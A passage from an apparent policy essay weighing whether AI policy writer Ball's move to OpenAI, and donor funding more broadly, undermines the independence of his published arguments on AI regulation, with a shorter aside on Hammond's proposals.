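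Ball denied the charge in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, about a month before he announced the new job. He wrote that nobody needs "byzantine theories" to explain his views, because he is trying to deal with both catastrophic risk and the state's wish to control AI. His record is better evidence than his denial. He defended Anthropic in a dispute that won OpenAI a military contract, and after Mythos he proposed government tests that could have delayed any company's next model. When Axios reported his move, it described him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. This record makes it unlikely that he was doing OpenAI's bidding before he joined. It is weaker evidence against the view that he is too sympathetic to AI companies in general, since they all gain when the government finds it harder to punish one of them.

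Money can also influence a debate without changing anyone's mind. Donors can fund researchers who already hold a convenient view, and companies can hire them. FAI's open voice policy protects its staff from being told what to write, but it can't stop donors from deciding which subjects get the most staff. Donors can influence groups that campaign for stricter rules in the same way.

Hammond is a less likely target. His 2023 plan would have required companies to train their largest models in government data centres, and the export controls he supports reduce chipmakers' sales. But he also wants the government to buy and use much more AI, which would benefit the companies that sell it.

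None of this shows whether the arguments are right. A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, whoever points this out, and anyone can read the Fable order and judge whether it was arbitrary. But some of Ball's claims, such as his suspicion that no leading laboratory would release a model able to overthrow the government, depend on his own judgement of how AI companies behave. Readers have more reason to doubt those claims now that he works for one of these companies.

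The job may also affect what Ball leaves out. He has apparently not responded fully to the Hugging Face attack. There could be innocent reasons, such as advice from lawyers, but he would probably have written about it at length if he had been independent. His independence will be easier to judge when OpenAI opposes a bill that fits his published principles, such as one requiring companies to disclose models they use only internally.
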